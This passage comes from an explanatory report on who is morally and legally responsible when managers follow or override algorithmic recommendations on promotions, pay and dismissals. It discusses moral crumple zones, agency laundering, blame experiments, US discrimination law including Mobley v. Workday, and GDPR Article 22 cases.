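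After the bad promotion, each person has a truthful defense. The vendor did not choose the handler, HR did not make the decision, the executive had never heard of him, and the manager relied on a tool her employer had told her to trust. Blaming whoever is at the top may punish someone who could not have prevented the harm, and blaming the company as a whole does not distinguish people who were careful from those who were careless.

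Thompson thinks we can hold individuals responsible much more often than people usually assume, by rejecting certain excuses and describing outcomes more precisely. One such excuse is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." This is often true in an organisation, because people are replaceable. But if it excuses one person it excuses all the others, and then no one is responsible for something that several people did. More precise descriptions help because, even when there is no single answer to who caused a bad promotion, we can probably identify who took the warning off the screen and who knew about the shouting and said nothing.

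HR can be entirely to blame for hiding the warning and the manager entirely to blame for ignoring what she saw, because blaming one does not make the other less responsible.

Sometimes the harm is much greater than the sum of the individual faults. A hundred managers may each accept one slightly doubtful recommendation and together keep nearly every trainer in the company from promotion. Thompson proposes putting named people in charge of monitoring how an organisation works and changing it where necessary. If they see such a pattern and do nothing, it will be clear whom to blame. They need to be independent and well informed, but he admits that these requirements conflict, because people often learn how an organisation really works from friends inside it.

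### Blame that lands on the nearest person

Organisations sometimes blame the wrong person for a failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a failure she had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

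She points out that designers, managers, regulators and operators share control of such a system. When it fails, she argues, people look first at the operator, who was there and did something visible. If the machine worked as its designers intended, it seems faultless, which leaves human error as the explanation. The operator then gets more blame than their share of control justifies.

During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was left, and the plant's managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the trouble began. When an Air France jet crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people, American coverage focused on the pilots. They had made a basic mistake, but only after ice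 blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, and the two junior pilots were more used to monitoring the plane than flying it. Airbus knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on that plane.

Something similar can happen to a manager without any public disaster. The company can say that the final decision was hers if she follows bad advice, or that she ignored the data if she rejects good advice. In both cases she gets the blame and no one asks about the software. IBM says that managers have the last word on raises. That may be accurate about who enters the decision, but we learn very little from it about who understood the recommendation.

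Not every manager who complains of unfair blame is in this position. Elish objects to looking at the actions of the Three Mile Island operators in isolation, but she does not deny that they made the accident worse. The claims manager who had seen the outbursts had real control over the promotion, so the system's recommendation does not make her a crumple zone. A manager would be one if she had seen nothing, HR had hidden the warning from her, and the company held her responsible for the bullying.

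Elish also discusses the Therac-25, a radiation machine whose operators escaped blame. In the 1980s it gave several cancer patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first one, and by then months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. A bad promotion also takes a long time to come to light, but the delay may not help the manager, because hardly anyone investigates an ordinary promotion and the first explanation someone gives in a meeting may last.

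### A choice passed off as the software's

A company can also use software to keep people from asking about its own choices. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, call this agency laundering, by comparison with mixing illegal cash into the takings of an honest business. They say that someone launders her agency when all of the following hold:

1. She is morally responsible for some area, such as promotions.
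2. She makes a tool, a process or another person part of the cause of what happens there.
3. She suggests that it has qualities that matter morally, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This obscures how much she herself caused.
5. As a result, she does not properly account for what happened.

Their first example, which involves no computer, is the head of a university department who wants to abolish a subject. She has the authority to do it but would rather not face the colleagues who teach it, so she hands the question to a committee whose members she knows will vote to abolish it. When the teachers complain, she says the committee decided.

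HR at the insurance company could do the same with a promotion model. Suppose HR thinks that training takes too much time away from claims, so it has the vendor give training no weight, knowing that the trainer will then never come top. When she asks why she was passed over, HR tells her that the model compared everyone on the same objective data, which is true but hides the real reason. HR may even be right that the company has too many trainers, but it wrongs her by denying her the chance to argue about it. If HR had announced and defended the weighting, the model could have produced the same ranking without any laundering.

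Rubel and colleagues think Houston's school district laundered its agency when it used value-added scores to remove teachers. The district defended the scores as a reliable measure of student progress, but the question was how much of that progress any one teacher had caused. In their view, the district therefore told teachers they were ineffective when this was probably not why their students had done badly. The case clearly meets the first three conditions. The fourth is more doubtful, because the district had set a public goal for the departure of low-scoring teachers, which made its responsibility for the policy clear.

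A manager can also launder her agency. If she wants the handler because he is her friend, but tells the trainer that "the system chose him", she has used the recommendation as the head of department used the committee. This is easier when she follows the advice than when she overrides it, because after an override she has no one else's decision to point to.

A manager can avoid laundering by giving her own reasons. Rubel and colleagues contrast Houston with the case of Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge sentenced after seeing a computer's estimate that he was likely to reoffend. The judge also relied on Loomis's conduct and history, and the state's supreme court said that judges need independent reasons to support any use of such scores. Rubel and colleagues conclude that this was not laundering, although they admit that the judge might have fitted his reasons to the score afterwards. The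 same suspicion arises about a manager whose explanation merely repeats the factors on her screen.

They are also wary of claims that there is a responsibility gap, though they leave open whether real gaps exist. If a toy manufacturer sells a robot without testing whether it might knock over a small child, then says that nobody could have predicted what a learning machine would do, it is using talk of a gap to launder its agency. An HR department that says "nobody knows why the model chose him" should at least have to explain why it bought a model whose choices nobody can explain.

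### "I was told to follow it"

A manager who uses this excuse is claiming she was compelled, and how far that excuses her depends on what else she could have done. Thompson observes that when officials say "I had no choice", they usually mean that they did not choose their options. He borrows Aristotle's example of a captain in a storm who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain is still responsible for what he does, but it is fair to judge him only against the alternatives he had.

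Under the insurance company's policy, the manager could override the recommendation by writing a sentence about the two outbursts. "I was told to follow it" is then a weak excuse, because she was also told how to override it. The excuse gets stronger the more she risks by refusing. If her director has punished the last three people who overrode a recommendation, she is less to blame than the written policy suggests.

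An adherence target moves part of the blame from managers to the executive who sets it. Suppose 15% of the software's recommendations are wrong, and each manager receives twenty and must carry out 90% of them. On average, three of a manager's twenty are wrong, but she may decline only two. Across 200 managers, there are about 600 bad recommendations and only 400 refusals, so at least 200 bad decisions would go through even if every manager spotted every mistake. An executive who knows the error rate can work out that some employees must suffer, though not which ones. A manager has a good excuse for carrying out a third bad recommendation if she has already used both refusals on worse ones, but not if she used them to do favours for friends.

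When a manager is ordered to follow the algorithm's advice and promote the handler, responsibility for that choice passes mainly to those who gave the order. But they may not know about the shouting, as she does. If she keeps quiet, she is to blame for their deciding without that information. If she tells her director and he orders the promotion anyway, most of the blame is his, because he has both the knowledge and the control.

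The manager has no duty to refuse most mistaken instructions. If the company insists on giving a 10% raise to an analyst who is leaving anyway, she can say that it will be wasted and then approve it, since the money belongs to the company. She should refuse when she has good evidence that obeying would seriously wrong someone and her superiors will not listen, for example if they tell her to dismiss the trainer over complaints that she knows belong in another employee's file. Thompson rejects the excuse "Someone else will sign it if I don't", and the manager would still be to blame if she signed.

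How much blame a manager deserves for giving in still depends on what she would lose by refusing. A manager who would lose her job, and with it her family's home, deserves less blame than one who would lose a bonus. The more serious threat partly excuses her, and it makes the conduct of whoever threatened her worse.

A manager who disobeys is responsible for that choice. If she secretly ignores a mandate to follow the advice and turns out to be wrong, she has little excuse, because she took the decision away from the people entitled to make it and gave them no chance to correct her.

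### Whom do people actually blame?

How people assign blame does not determine who deserves it. The philosopher Marina Oshana, quoted by Rubel and colleagues, argues that resentment is a fitting response to a person's responsibility, not the source of it. But how people assign blame still matters to a manager, because her director and staff will judge her.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 native English speakers recruited online. Participants read about a two-member team that processed loan applications at a bank. The team was either two employees or an employee and an AI system. An internal audit found that the team had made a mistake, but the story did not indicate which member had caused it. Participants rated how much of the responsibility belonged to the employee on a slider from 0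 to 100. In some versions they imagined being that employee.

| The team's mistake | Who the employee was | Share when paired with a person | Share when paired with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending (study 1) | The participant | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Falsifying clients' finances (study 2) | Someone else | 51.4 | 64.6 |
| Filing errors (study 2) | Someone else | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| Lending more than clients could repay (study 3) | The participant | 48.5 | 58.9 |
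| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | Someone else | 55.1 | 64.1 |
| Discriminatory lending (study 4) | The participant | 45.3 | 55.6 |

The employee's share was between 7 and 13 points higher with an AI partner every time, even when participants were judging themselves and had a motive to blame the machine. The seriousness of the mistake made no detectable difference. The effect seems to arise partly because participants thought the employee had more autonomy relative to an AI system than relative to a colleague, which statistically accounted for about 5 of the 12 points in the second study. Neither how much of a mind they thought the AI had nor a feeling that AI threatened their own worth explained the effect.

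The results are consistent, but they do not show that people would blame a manager more than the company. The slider divided blame only between the employee and the machine, so participants could not blame the bank that paired the two, the department that wrote the rules or the vendor. A larger share for the employee may also just mean that participants blamed the machine less. The cases were imaginary and came from a single industry, and the researchers did not preregister the studies by publicly committing to an analysis plan beforehand.

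Nyilasy and colleagues treat an even split as correct because the story gave no reason to suspect either member. That would be right for two human colleagues. But if a machine cannot be morally responsible at all, the employee's share of 65 is not too high compared with the AI's 35. It may be far too high compared with what the bank's management deserved, which the experiments could not measure.

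Earlier research often found the opposite. Nyilasy and colleagues cite studies in which people readily blamed an AI system when something went wrong, or blamed it more than they would blame a person for the same error. They suggest that those studies mostly treated the human and the machine as separate, or treated the human as merely receiving the machine's output. In a team, observers look for whoever was free to act differently, and they identify the human. The wording of the question probably matters too. Someone can be angrier with a machine than she would be with a person who made the same mistake, and still think that the person working beside the machine should have caught it.

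Nyilasy and colleagues note that people generally blame someone less for acting under orders. They suggest that the effect could reverse if the human had to follow a set procedure, though they did not test this. A reversal would fit Albright's explanation of the Kentucky bail judges, who could now share the blame with the legislature. A manager may likewise be better protected by saying that the director told her to follow the advice than by saying that she relied on the software.

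None of the bank employees in these stories accepted or rejected any advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) directly compared accepting advice with rejecting it. In this experiment, 2,000 American adults each read about a doctor who either accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment recommendation and whose patient was then harmed. When the AI had recommended standard treatment, people judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended an unusual treatment, people showed no similar leniency toward a doctor who rejected it and gave the standard one.

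This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment in which workers marked others down for relying on AI. But those workers were rating performance, and no one had come to harm. Relying on a machine may make someone look less able before anything goes wrong and more prudent afterwards. This explanation is only a guess, since the two results also come from quite different jobs.

Promotions have no standard treatment, so observers may judge a manager by what her colleagues usually do. Thompson, drawing on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, notes that when we single out one of many causes as "the" cause, we often choose the act we did not expect. Where managers seldom reject the software's advice, as at IBM, that act is an override. If a manager rejects the advice and promotes the trainer, who then fails as team leader, people will probably attribute the failure to her override. If she accepts the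 advice and the handler fails, they may attribute it to the handler, because managers usually accept the recommendation. The manager who overrode may still have had the better reasons, and her director can find out only by asking what she knew about the two candidates when she chose.

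## Who is legally liable for the decision?

In the United States, an employer can usually make a foolish or unfair decision about an employee without breaking the law. If the insurance company promotes the claims handler who shouts at trainees, the woman it passed over cannot sue just because she was the better candidate. She needs a specific legal ground, and most of the argument over software has been about discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) protects people aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) protects people with disabilities. Public employees also have constitutional rights, which is how Houston's teachers won.

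### The employer answers for its managers

Under these laws, the employer is liable for its managers' decisions about pay, promotion and dismissal, whether they followed the software's advice or ignored it. Connecticut has put this rule into a statute for cases where the manager followed the advice. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that the statute has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims since 1 October 2026.

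A manager usually cannot be held personally liable under Title VII or the ADEA. The federal appeals court for the western states decided this in 1993, in *Miller v. Maxwell's International*, and other appeals courts agree. *Mobley v. Workday* (N.D. Cal. 2024), an order in a case against a software vendor, summarizes *Miller*'s two reasons. First, Congress exempted small employers (those with fewer than 15 employees under Title VII, or 20 under the ADEA) to protect people with limited resources, so it can hardly have meant to make individual supervisors liable. Second, an employer that has paid damages for a manager's discrimination will soon correct the manager.

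The second reason is weaker if the manager was following software. Correcting her won't fix the model, and a company that responds to a lawsuit by telling managers to follow the advice more closely may repeat the violation on a larger scale.

Other laws do let an employee sue a manager personally.

| Law | What it protects | Can the employee sue the manager? |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII, ADEA, ADA | Race, sex, age, disability and other traits | Generally no |
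| Section 1981 (Civil Rights Act of 1866) | Race, in making and carrying out contracts | Yes, in most federal courts, if she took part personally |
| Equal Pay Act | Equal pay for women and men doing equal work | Yes, if she has enough control to count as an employer |
| Family and Medical Leave Act | Leave for illness or family care | Yes, on much the same condition |
| Section 1983 | Federal rights, against state and local officials | Yes, though officials have a partial immunity |
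| California's Fair Employment and Housing Act | Race, sex, age, disability and other traits | For harassment, but not for a discriminatory personnel decision |

Suppose the insurance company's software advises against a raise for a claims handler and lists "11 weeks absent" among its factors. If those weeks were protected medical leave, the law forbids employers to count them against him. A manager who controls his pay and accepts the advice might then be sued personally, even though the software introduced his absence as a factor and she bore him no ill will.

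### When the bias came from somebody else

An unprejudiced manager can still make a discriminatory decision if she relies on someone who is prejudiced. Lawyers call liability for such a decision "cat's paw" liability, after a fable in which a cat burns its paw pulling roasting chestnuts out of a fire for a monkey, who eats them.

The leading case concerned Vincent Staub, a hospital technician and army reservist. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, the hospital put him on probation after a write-up for allegedly leaving his work area without permission. His supervisors wrote him up again for the same thing and recommended his dismissal. A human resources manager reviewed his file and dismissed him as they recommended. She was not hostile to reservists, but there was evidence that the supervisors were.

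In March 2011 the Supreme Court ruled for Staub by eight votes to none. According to SCOTUSblog's *Staub v. Proctor Hospital*, an employer can be liable if a supervisor, out of bias, does something intended to get an employee dismissed or otherwise penalized, and that act is a sufficiently direct ("proximate") cause of the penalty. Staub sued under a statute that protects members of the armed services, but the Court noted that the statute is very similar to Title VII.

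The hospital argued that the HR manager's own investigation should protect it. Proskauer's *The Take-Aways from the Supreme Court's Cat's Paw Decision* explains that the Court declined to make that a firm rule. An investigation helps the employer if it finds reasons for the penalty that are unrelated to the biased act. But according to Mondaq's *An Employment Decision Can Be Discriminatory*, the biased report may still be a cause of the penalty if the decision-maker takes it into account without finding that the penalty was "entirely justified" on other grounds, so rereading the same biased file gives the employer little protection.

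The Supreme Court did not consider software in *Staub*, so applying the ruling to a talent recommendation is an argument by analogy. The analogy is close in some cases. Suppose a supervisor at the insurance company wants to get rid of a claims handler because of her religion, and gives her a rating of 2 out of 5, knowing that the redundancy software relies on ratings. The software puts her near the top of its list, and a new manager, who has never met the supervisor, accepts the list. The supervisor was biased, intended the result and helped to cause it. The new manager received her opinion through the software, much as the hospital's HR manager received the supervisors' opinions through the file. The claims handler may find causation easier to prove than Staub did, because an expert could rerun the model without the rating and see whether she was still on the list.

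The analogy is much weaker when nobody intended the result. Suppose that over ten years, hundreds of managers rated women slightly too low, and a model trained on those ratings now recommends fewer women for promotion. None of those managers was trying to block the trainer's promotion this spring, and software has no motives. The Court in *Staub* also left open whether an employer would be liable if the bias came from a co-worker rather than a supervisor, so even some human sources of bias may fall outside the rule. Supporters of a broader reading can fairly reply that an employer should not be better off because it combined many people's prejudices before acting on them. But *Staub* requires that someone meant to do harm, and American law addresses unintended harm under a different theory.

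### Unequal results without a motive

Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, while disparate impact is the use of a practice that looks neutral but falls more heavily on a protected group. A disparate-impact claim under Title VII proceeds in stages:

1. The employee shows a significant difference between groups, identifies the practice responsible and shows that it caused the difference.
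2. The employer can defend the practice by proving that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The employee can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an available alternative that would serve its needs with less unequal results.

If the insurance company's software recommends promotion for 30% of eligible men and 15% of eligible women, the trainer does not have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate, but she does have to show that the software caused the gap in promotions. That will be easy if managers accept nearly every recommendation, and harder if they often depart from it, because their overrides might have caused the gap. The company would then have to show that the model measures something the job requires. Showing that it predicts whom the company promoted in the past would be a weak defense if those promotions were biased.

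### Throwing out the results can also be illegal

Discarding the recommendations as soon as a company discovers such a gap can be legally risky, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows. In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a consultancy $100,000 to design them. The consultants interviewed officers and rode along with them to learn what the jobs involved, and included extra minority firefighters at that stage so that the exams would not accidentally favour white candidates. The results still differed greatly by race.

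| Exam | White candidates who passed | Black candidates who passed | Hispanic candidates who passed | Eligible for immediate promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) | 10 white |
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 7 white, 2 Hispanic |

Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others threatened to sue if it didn't. The city discarded the results, and white and Hispanic firefighters who had passed sued. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the city had violated Title VII. The city had rejected the results because the higher-scoring candidates were white, which is disparate treatment unless the employer has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

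The pass rates were enough to start a disparate-impact case against the city, but they did not show that the city would lose. The exams were closely tied to the jobs, and the city had no good evidence that using them meant refusing an equally valid alternative. The city also had not asked the consultants for the technical report its contract entitled it to, which would have described how the exams worked and analysed the results.

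Suppose HR at the insurance company deletes a list of recommended promotions solely because too few of the people on it are Black. If the model is sound, the white employees at the top of the list have a claim much like the firefighters'. HR is in a far better position if it first investigates and finds that the model rewards unbroken service, which has little to do with leading a claims team. HR would then have evidence that the company could not defend the model, and a reason to reject it that applies to everyone regardless of race. *Ricci* also lets employers consider fairness between races while designing a test, so the best time to look for such problems is before anyone receives a recommendation.

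*Ricci* doesn't require managers to follow scores. If a manager declines to promote the top-ranked handler because she saw him shout at a trainee, she is not acting on his race, so he has no claim under *Ricci*.

### A pattern in one manager's overrides

A manager's overrides can be evidence of disparate treatment. An employee can make out that claim by showing that she belongs to a protected group, was qualified, was harmed by a decision, and was treated worse than similar people outside the group. Under the framework from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), the employer must then give a legitimate reason, and the employee tries to show that it is a pretext.

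The insurance manager received 40 recommendations, half of them about women, and made ten overrides, nine of them against women. If she had picked the ten at random, nine or more would have concerned women only about once in 240 tries. A lawyer would then look for comparable men. If she declined three women's raises with the code "no budget left" and approved three men's raises of the same size that fortnight, the code would look like a pretext. The employer's position is worse because its own software had recommended the women's raises.

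If a manager rejected the software's recommended raises more often for women than for men, that would not by itself prove discrimination. She may manage two teams, one of them mostly female and with a small budget, or the software may have recommended raises for women who had already resigned. If managers followed every recommendation, the company would have no such pattern to explain, but the legal risk would shift to the software, where a single fault affects everyone.

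### Can the vendor be liable too?

In 2023 Derek Mobley sued Workday, an HR software company, instead of the employers he had applied to, claiming discrimination by race, age and disability. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screen applicants with Workday's software, and that all of them turned him down. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

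Workday replied that it sells software and employs none of these applicants. Mobley argued that it was still liable as an employment agency, an agent of the employers or an indirect employer. Judge Rita Lin rejected the first argument in July 2024, because an employment agency finds candidates for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself. She accepted the second, so she did not need to decide the third. The federal statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. She held that a company becomes an agent when an employer delegates to it a function that employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants, whether the company uses people or software to do it.

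She limited this with an example. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort people by birthday and filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because its product takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Mobley's complaint, by contrast, described software that recommended some candidates and rejected others.

Lin also asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer could not be liable for intentional discrimination unless it knew about the screening. Lin concluded that, without liability for agents, it seemed nobody would be liable for that discrimination. This is a legal version of the responsibility gap that Matthias described, except that the vendor is plainly at fault and the law only needed a way to hold it liable.

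The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces these laws, had supported Mobley. *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), by the law firm Seyfarth, calls the agency's position novel. Lin let Mobley's disparate-impact claims proceed but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. She did not find that Workday's software discriminated against anybody, because she was deciding only whether Mobley's allegations, if true, would be enough to support his claims.

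The agency theory fits some talent recommendations better than others. If a vendor's product only applies the insurance company's own rule, such as "propose 3% for anyone below the market median", it resembles the spreadsheet. A product that ranks staff by patterns it has found itself is closer to what Mobley described. But that ranking goes to a manager before anyone is promoted, and a vendor will say that she made the decision. How often managers depart from the ranking could therefore become evidence of whether the employer delegated any of the decision. The employer could still be liable even if the vendor were found to be its agent.

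### Where Mobley's case stands

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which people join by opting in. Workday had objected that its tools affect applicants differently at different employers. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), Lin thought it was enough that Mobley alleged one "unified policy" of using Workday's recommendation system on applicants.

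In March 2026, she rejected Workday's argument that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA (HR Dive, 2026). She also refused to strike out allegations about promotion and retention, so the case may come to apply more directly to advice about existing staff. She later let claims under California law go ahead, partly because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

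More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. In them, Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that each employer's recruiters decided whom to reject, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

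Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the collective consists of people whose applications failed. They would report failure at every employer, whether or not the features made it more likely. A useful test would compare the share of all older applicants who got through with the features on and with them off. Workday's point about who was scored is stronger, because people can hardly have missed out on a job through a recommendation that no software made.

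### The override log as evidence

A case like the one against Workday can depend heavily on records. Bot Mutiny reports that the data the plaintiffs obtained from Workday did not include ages and that, according to Workday, their expert therefore did not analyse age. An employee of the insurance company would be better placed because her employer knows her age and logs what the software recommended, when, and what the manager did next, though the employer could use that log too.

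| What the log shows | How an employee might use it | How the employer might use it |
|---|---|---|
| The manager accepted 20 recommendations within ten seconds each | The software in effect made these decisions, so its unequal results are the employer's practice | The manager treated everyone alike and singled nobody out |
| An override with a reason written that day | The reason differs from the one the company gives now | The reason predates the dispute, so nobody invented it for the trial |
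| Thirty managers entered "model ignores part-time work" | The company knew of the fault and of an alternative, and kept the model | Managers could correct the fault, and did |
| Similar override rates for men and women | An equal rate may hide smaller raises for women | The manager applied one standard |

The most useful entry in the record for an employee may be a recommendation she never saw. The woman whose manager refused her a 6% raise might not know that anyone had proposed it. A specific note made at the time also usually helps the manager more than what she remembers two years later.

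California's civil rights regulations on automated decisions took effect on 1 October 2025. They cover any computational process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" about an employment benefit, as quoted in Data Protection Report's *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025), so an employer can't avoid them by leaving the final decision to a manager. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) says that employers must keep employment records, including automated-decision data, for at least four years. The previous minimum was two years.

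The data include the system's inputs and outputs, and any data used to customise it for a particular employer. The insurance company's 40% flight-risk prediction and its proposed 10% raise would both count. The manager's override and her comment would almost certainly count too, because employers must also keep other records that deal with an employment practice and affect someone's benefits. But the rule only covers keeping records, so a company that never asked for reasons has none to keep. *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations* (Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, 2025) notes that an earlier draft would have covered all the data used to train the underlying model. Under the narrower rule, an employee may be able to see the software's output about her but not the data used to train the model.

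The regulations also make an employer's testing for bias, or lack of it, relevant to a claim or a defence. A court can consider how good, recent and broad the tests were, what they found and what the employer did in response. An employer that finds a problem and does nothing has therefore created evidence against itself, and one that never tests has no test results to cite in its defence.

California treats vendors much as Lin does. Its supreme court ruled in 2023 that a business acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable if it has at least five employees. Waddell and colleagues explain that the regulations define an agent as someone who exercises a function traditionally exercised by the employer. Earlier drafts of the regulations would have extended liability to people who merely design, advertise or sell algorithmic tools.

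### Washington steps back

The federal government has largely withdrawn from disparate-impact enforcement. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order's stated reason was that the theory pushes employers into racial balancing to avoid lawsuits. That is a serious worry after *Ricci*, though *Ricci* kept the theory and only limited what employers may do out of fear of such lawsuits. The EEOC also deleted its guidance on measuring the unequal effects of selection software, which it had cited in support of Mobley.

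Title VII still provides for disparate-impact claims, because an executive order can't repeal a statute. Employees can bring these claims without the government's help, as Mobley and the others are doing. In *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* (2025), the law firm Fisher Phillips predicted that federal agencies would bring few or no new cases on this theory, and that state agencies and private plaintiffs would bring more. New York and New Jersey have since made their own disparate-impact rules, according to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*. The loss of federal enforcement mainly hurts employees who can't find a lawyer, because proving disparate impact takes data and an expert.

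In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order itself could not cancel those laws, because only Congress can override a valid state law, either expressly or by passing a law that a court finds to conflict with it. California's regulations may be harder to challenge than a statute written only for AI, because they apply an ordinary discrimination law to software, and Title VII generally lets states have such laws.

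### A different burden in Britain and the European Union

Under Great Britain's Equality Act 2010, an employer is liable for discrimination by its staff in the course of their work, even if it did not know about or approve of it. The employer has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent the discrimination. Unlike Title VII, the Act also makes the individual manager liable, unless the employer said the conduct was lawful and the manager reasonably believed this. An HR department that tells managers they can lawfully follow the software may therefore protect them from liability without protecting the company.

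The burden of proof differs too. In Britain, once an employee proves facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination, the employer loses unless it proves that it did not discriminate. EU directives require member states to shift the burden in a similar way. An American employer only has to offer a legitimate reason, and the employee must then persuade the court that the real reason was discrimination. A jury that disbelieves the employer may find discrimination but does not have to.

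That difference could decide a case about software nobody can explain. In *Danfoss* (1989), employees of a Danish company could not tell how it had calculated their individual pay supplements. The EU's Court of Justice held that if a pay system completely lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women's average pay is lower than men's across a fairly large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. A European employer that cannot explain why the model proposed 2% for her may therefore lose for that reason, while an American employee would still have to prove what the model had done.

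## What makes a manager's review real, and what protects a manager who disagrees?

Discrimination law is mainly about whether an employer's decision was fair, but data protection law also depends on whether a person or software made it. Since May 2018, the EU has restricted important decisions that software makes on its own. Almost any employer can point to a manager who clicked "accept", so courts and regulators have had to work out how much a manager must do before the decision counts as hers. If she does all of it and then disagrees with the software, the law rarely protects her from an employer who objects.

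### When has a person decided?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on someone or affects them about as seriously. A dismissal clearly qualifies, and a missed promotion probably does. The leading judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the EU Court of Justice. A lender had turned a woman down after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA disclosed her score but not how it had weighted the factors, and said that lenders made the decisions.

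The EU's Court of Justice held that the credit score calculated by SCHUFA, a German credit agency, was itself an automated decision because lenders drew "strongly" on it. Banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant could not have found out how the score worked, because the agency would have had no duty to explain it and the bank would not have known.

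Suppose the insurance company's managers carry out 98% of the software's recommendations for dismissal. An employee's lawyer could argue that the ranking plays the "determining role" the court described, so the software has in effect decided. An employer that sets managers a high target for following the recommendations helps create evidence for this argument. The company could reply that it has both the ranking and the final say, so the employee, unlike the loan applicant, has only one organisation to deal with. The judgment doesn't settle which argument would win. If the employee's did, the company would need one of three exceptions: that the automated decision is necessary for a contract with her, that a law authorises it, or that she has explicitly consented to it.

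The Dutch courts have looked more closely at what the human did. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It said its software only flagged suspicious cases, and two members of a risk team then investigated each one. In 2021 a court in Amsterdam accepted this account, but only because the drivers had not disputed it (EU Law Analysis, 2021). The drivers did dispute it on appeal.

In April 2023, an appeal court ruled that Uber had not shown its staff's reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Fountain Court Chambers, 2023). Uber's internal protocols required the staff to examine other facts besides the software's findings, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. But WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* reports that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team, based in Kraków, had talked to a driver before making a final decision.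 The court therefore found that the decisions about three of the drivers were fully automated. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before deciding, which made it plausible that a person had really been involved.

An interview is decent evidence that the interviewer listened, but weaker evidence that she could have changed the result, since someone without that power can also conduct an interview.

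The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber nearly €825 million over automated deactivations, according to *Automated decisions*, a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that worked with it. Dastra, a privacy-compliance software company, reports that the Dutch authority expects reviewers to have real power to overturn the algorithm's decisions, and to use that power. Uber is appealing, which suspends the fine. It denies that its permanent deactivations were fully automated. It says it permanently deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021 and has since added human review and appeals. A separate collective claim, *Stichting WIE International v Uber*, relies on the same article to challenge the automatic setting of drivers' pay.

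The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would abandon the current prohibition, which has limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the proposed change.

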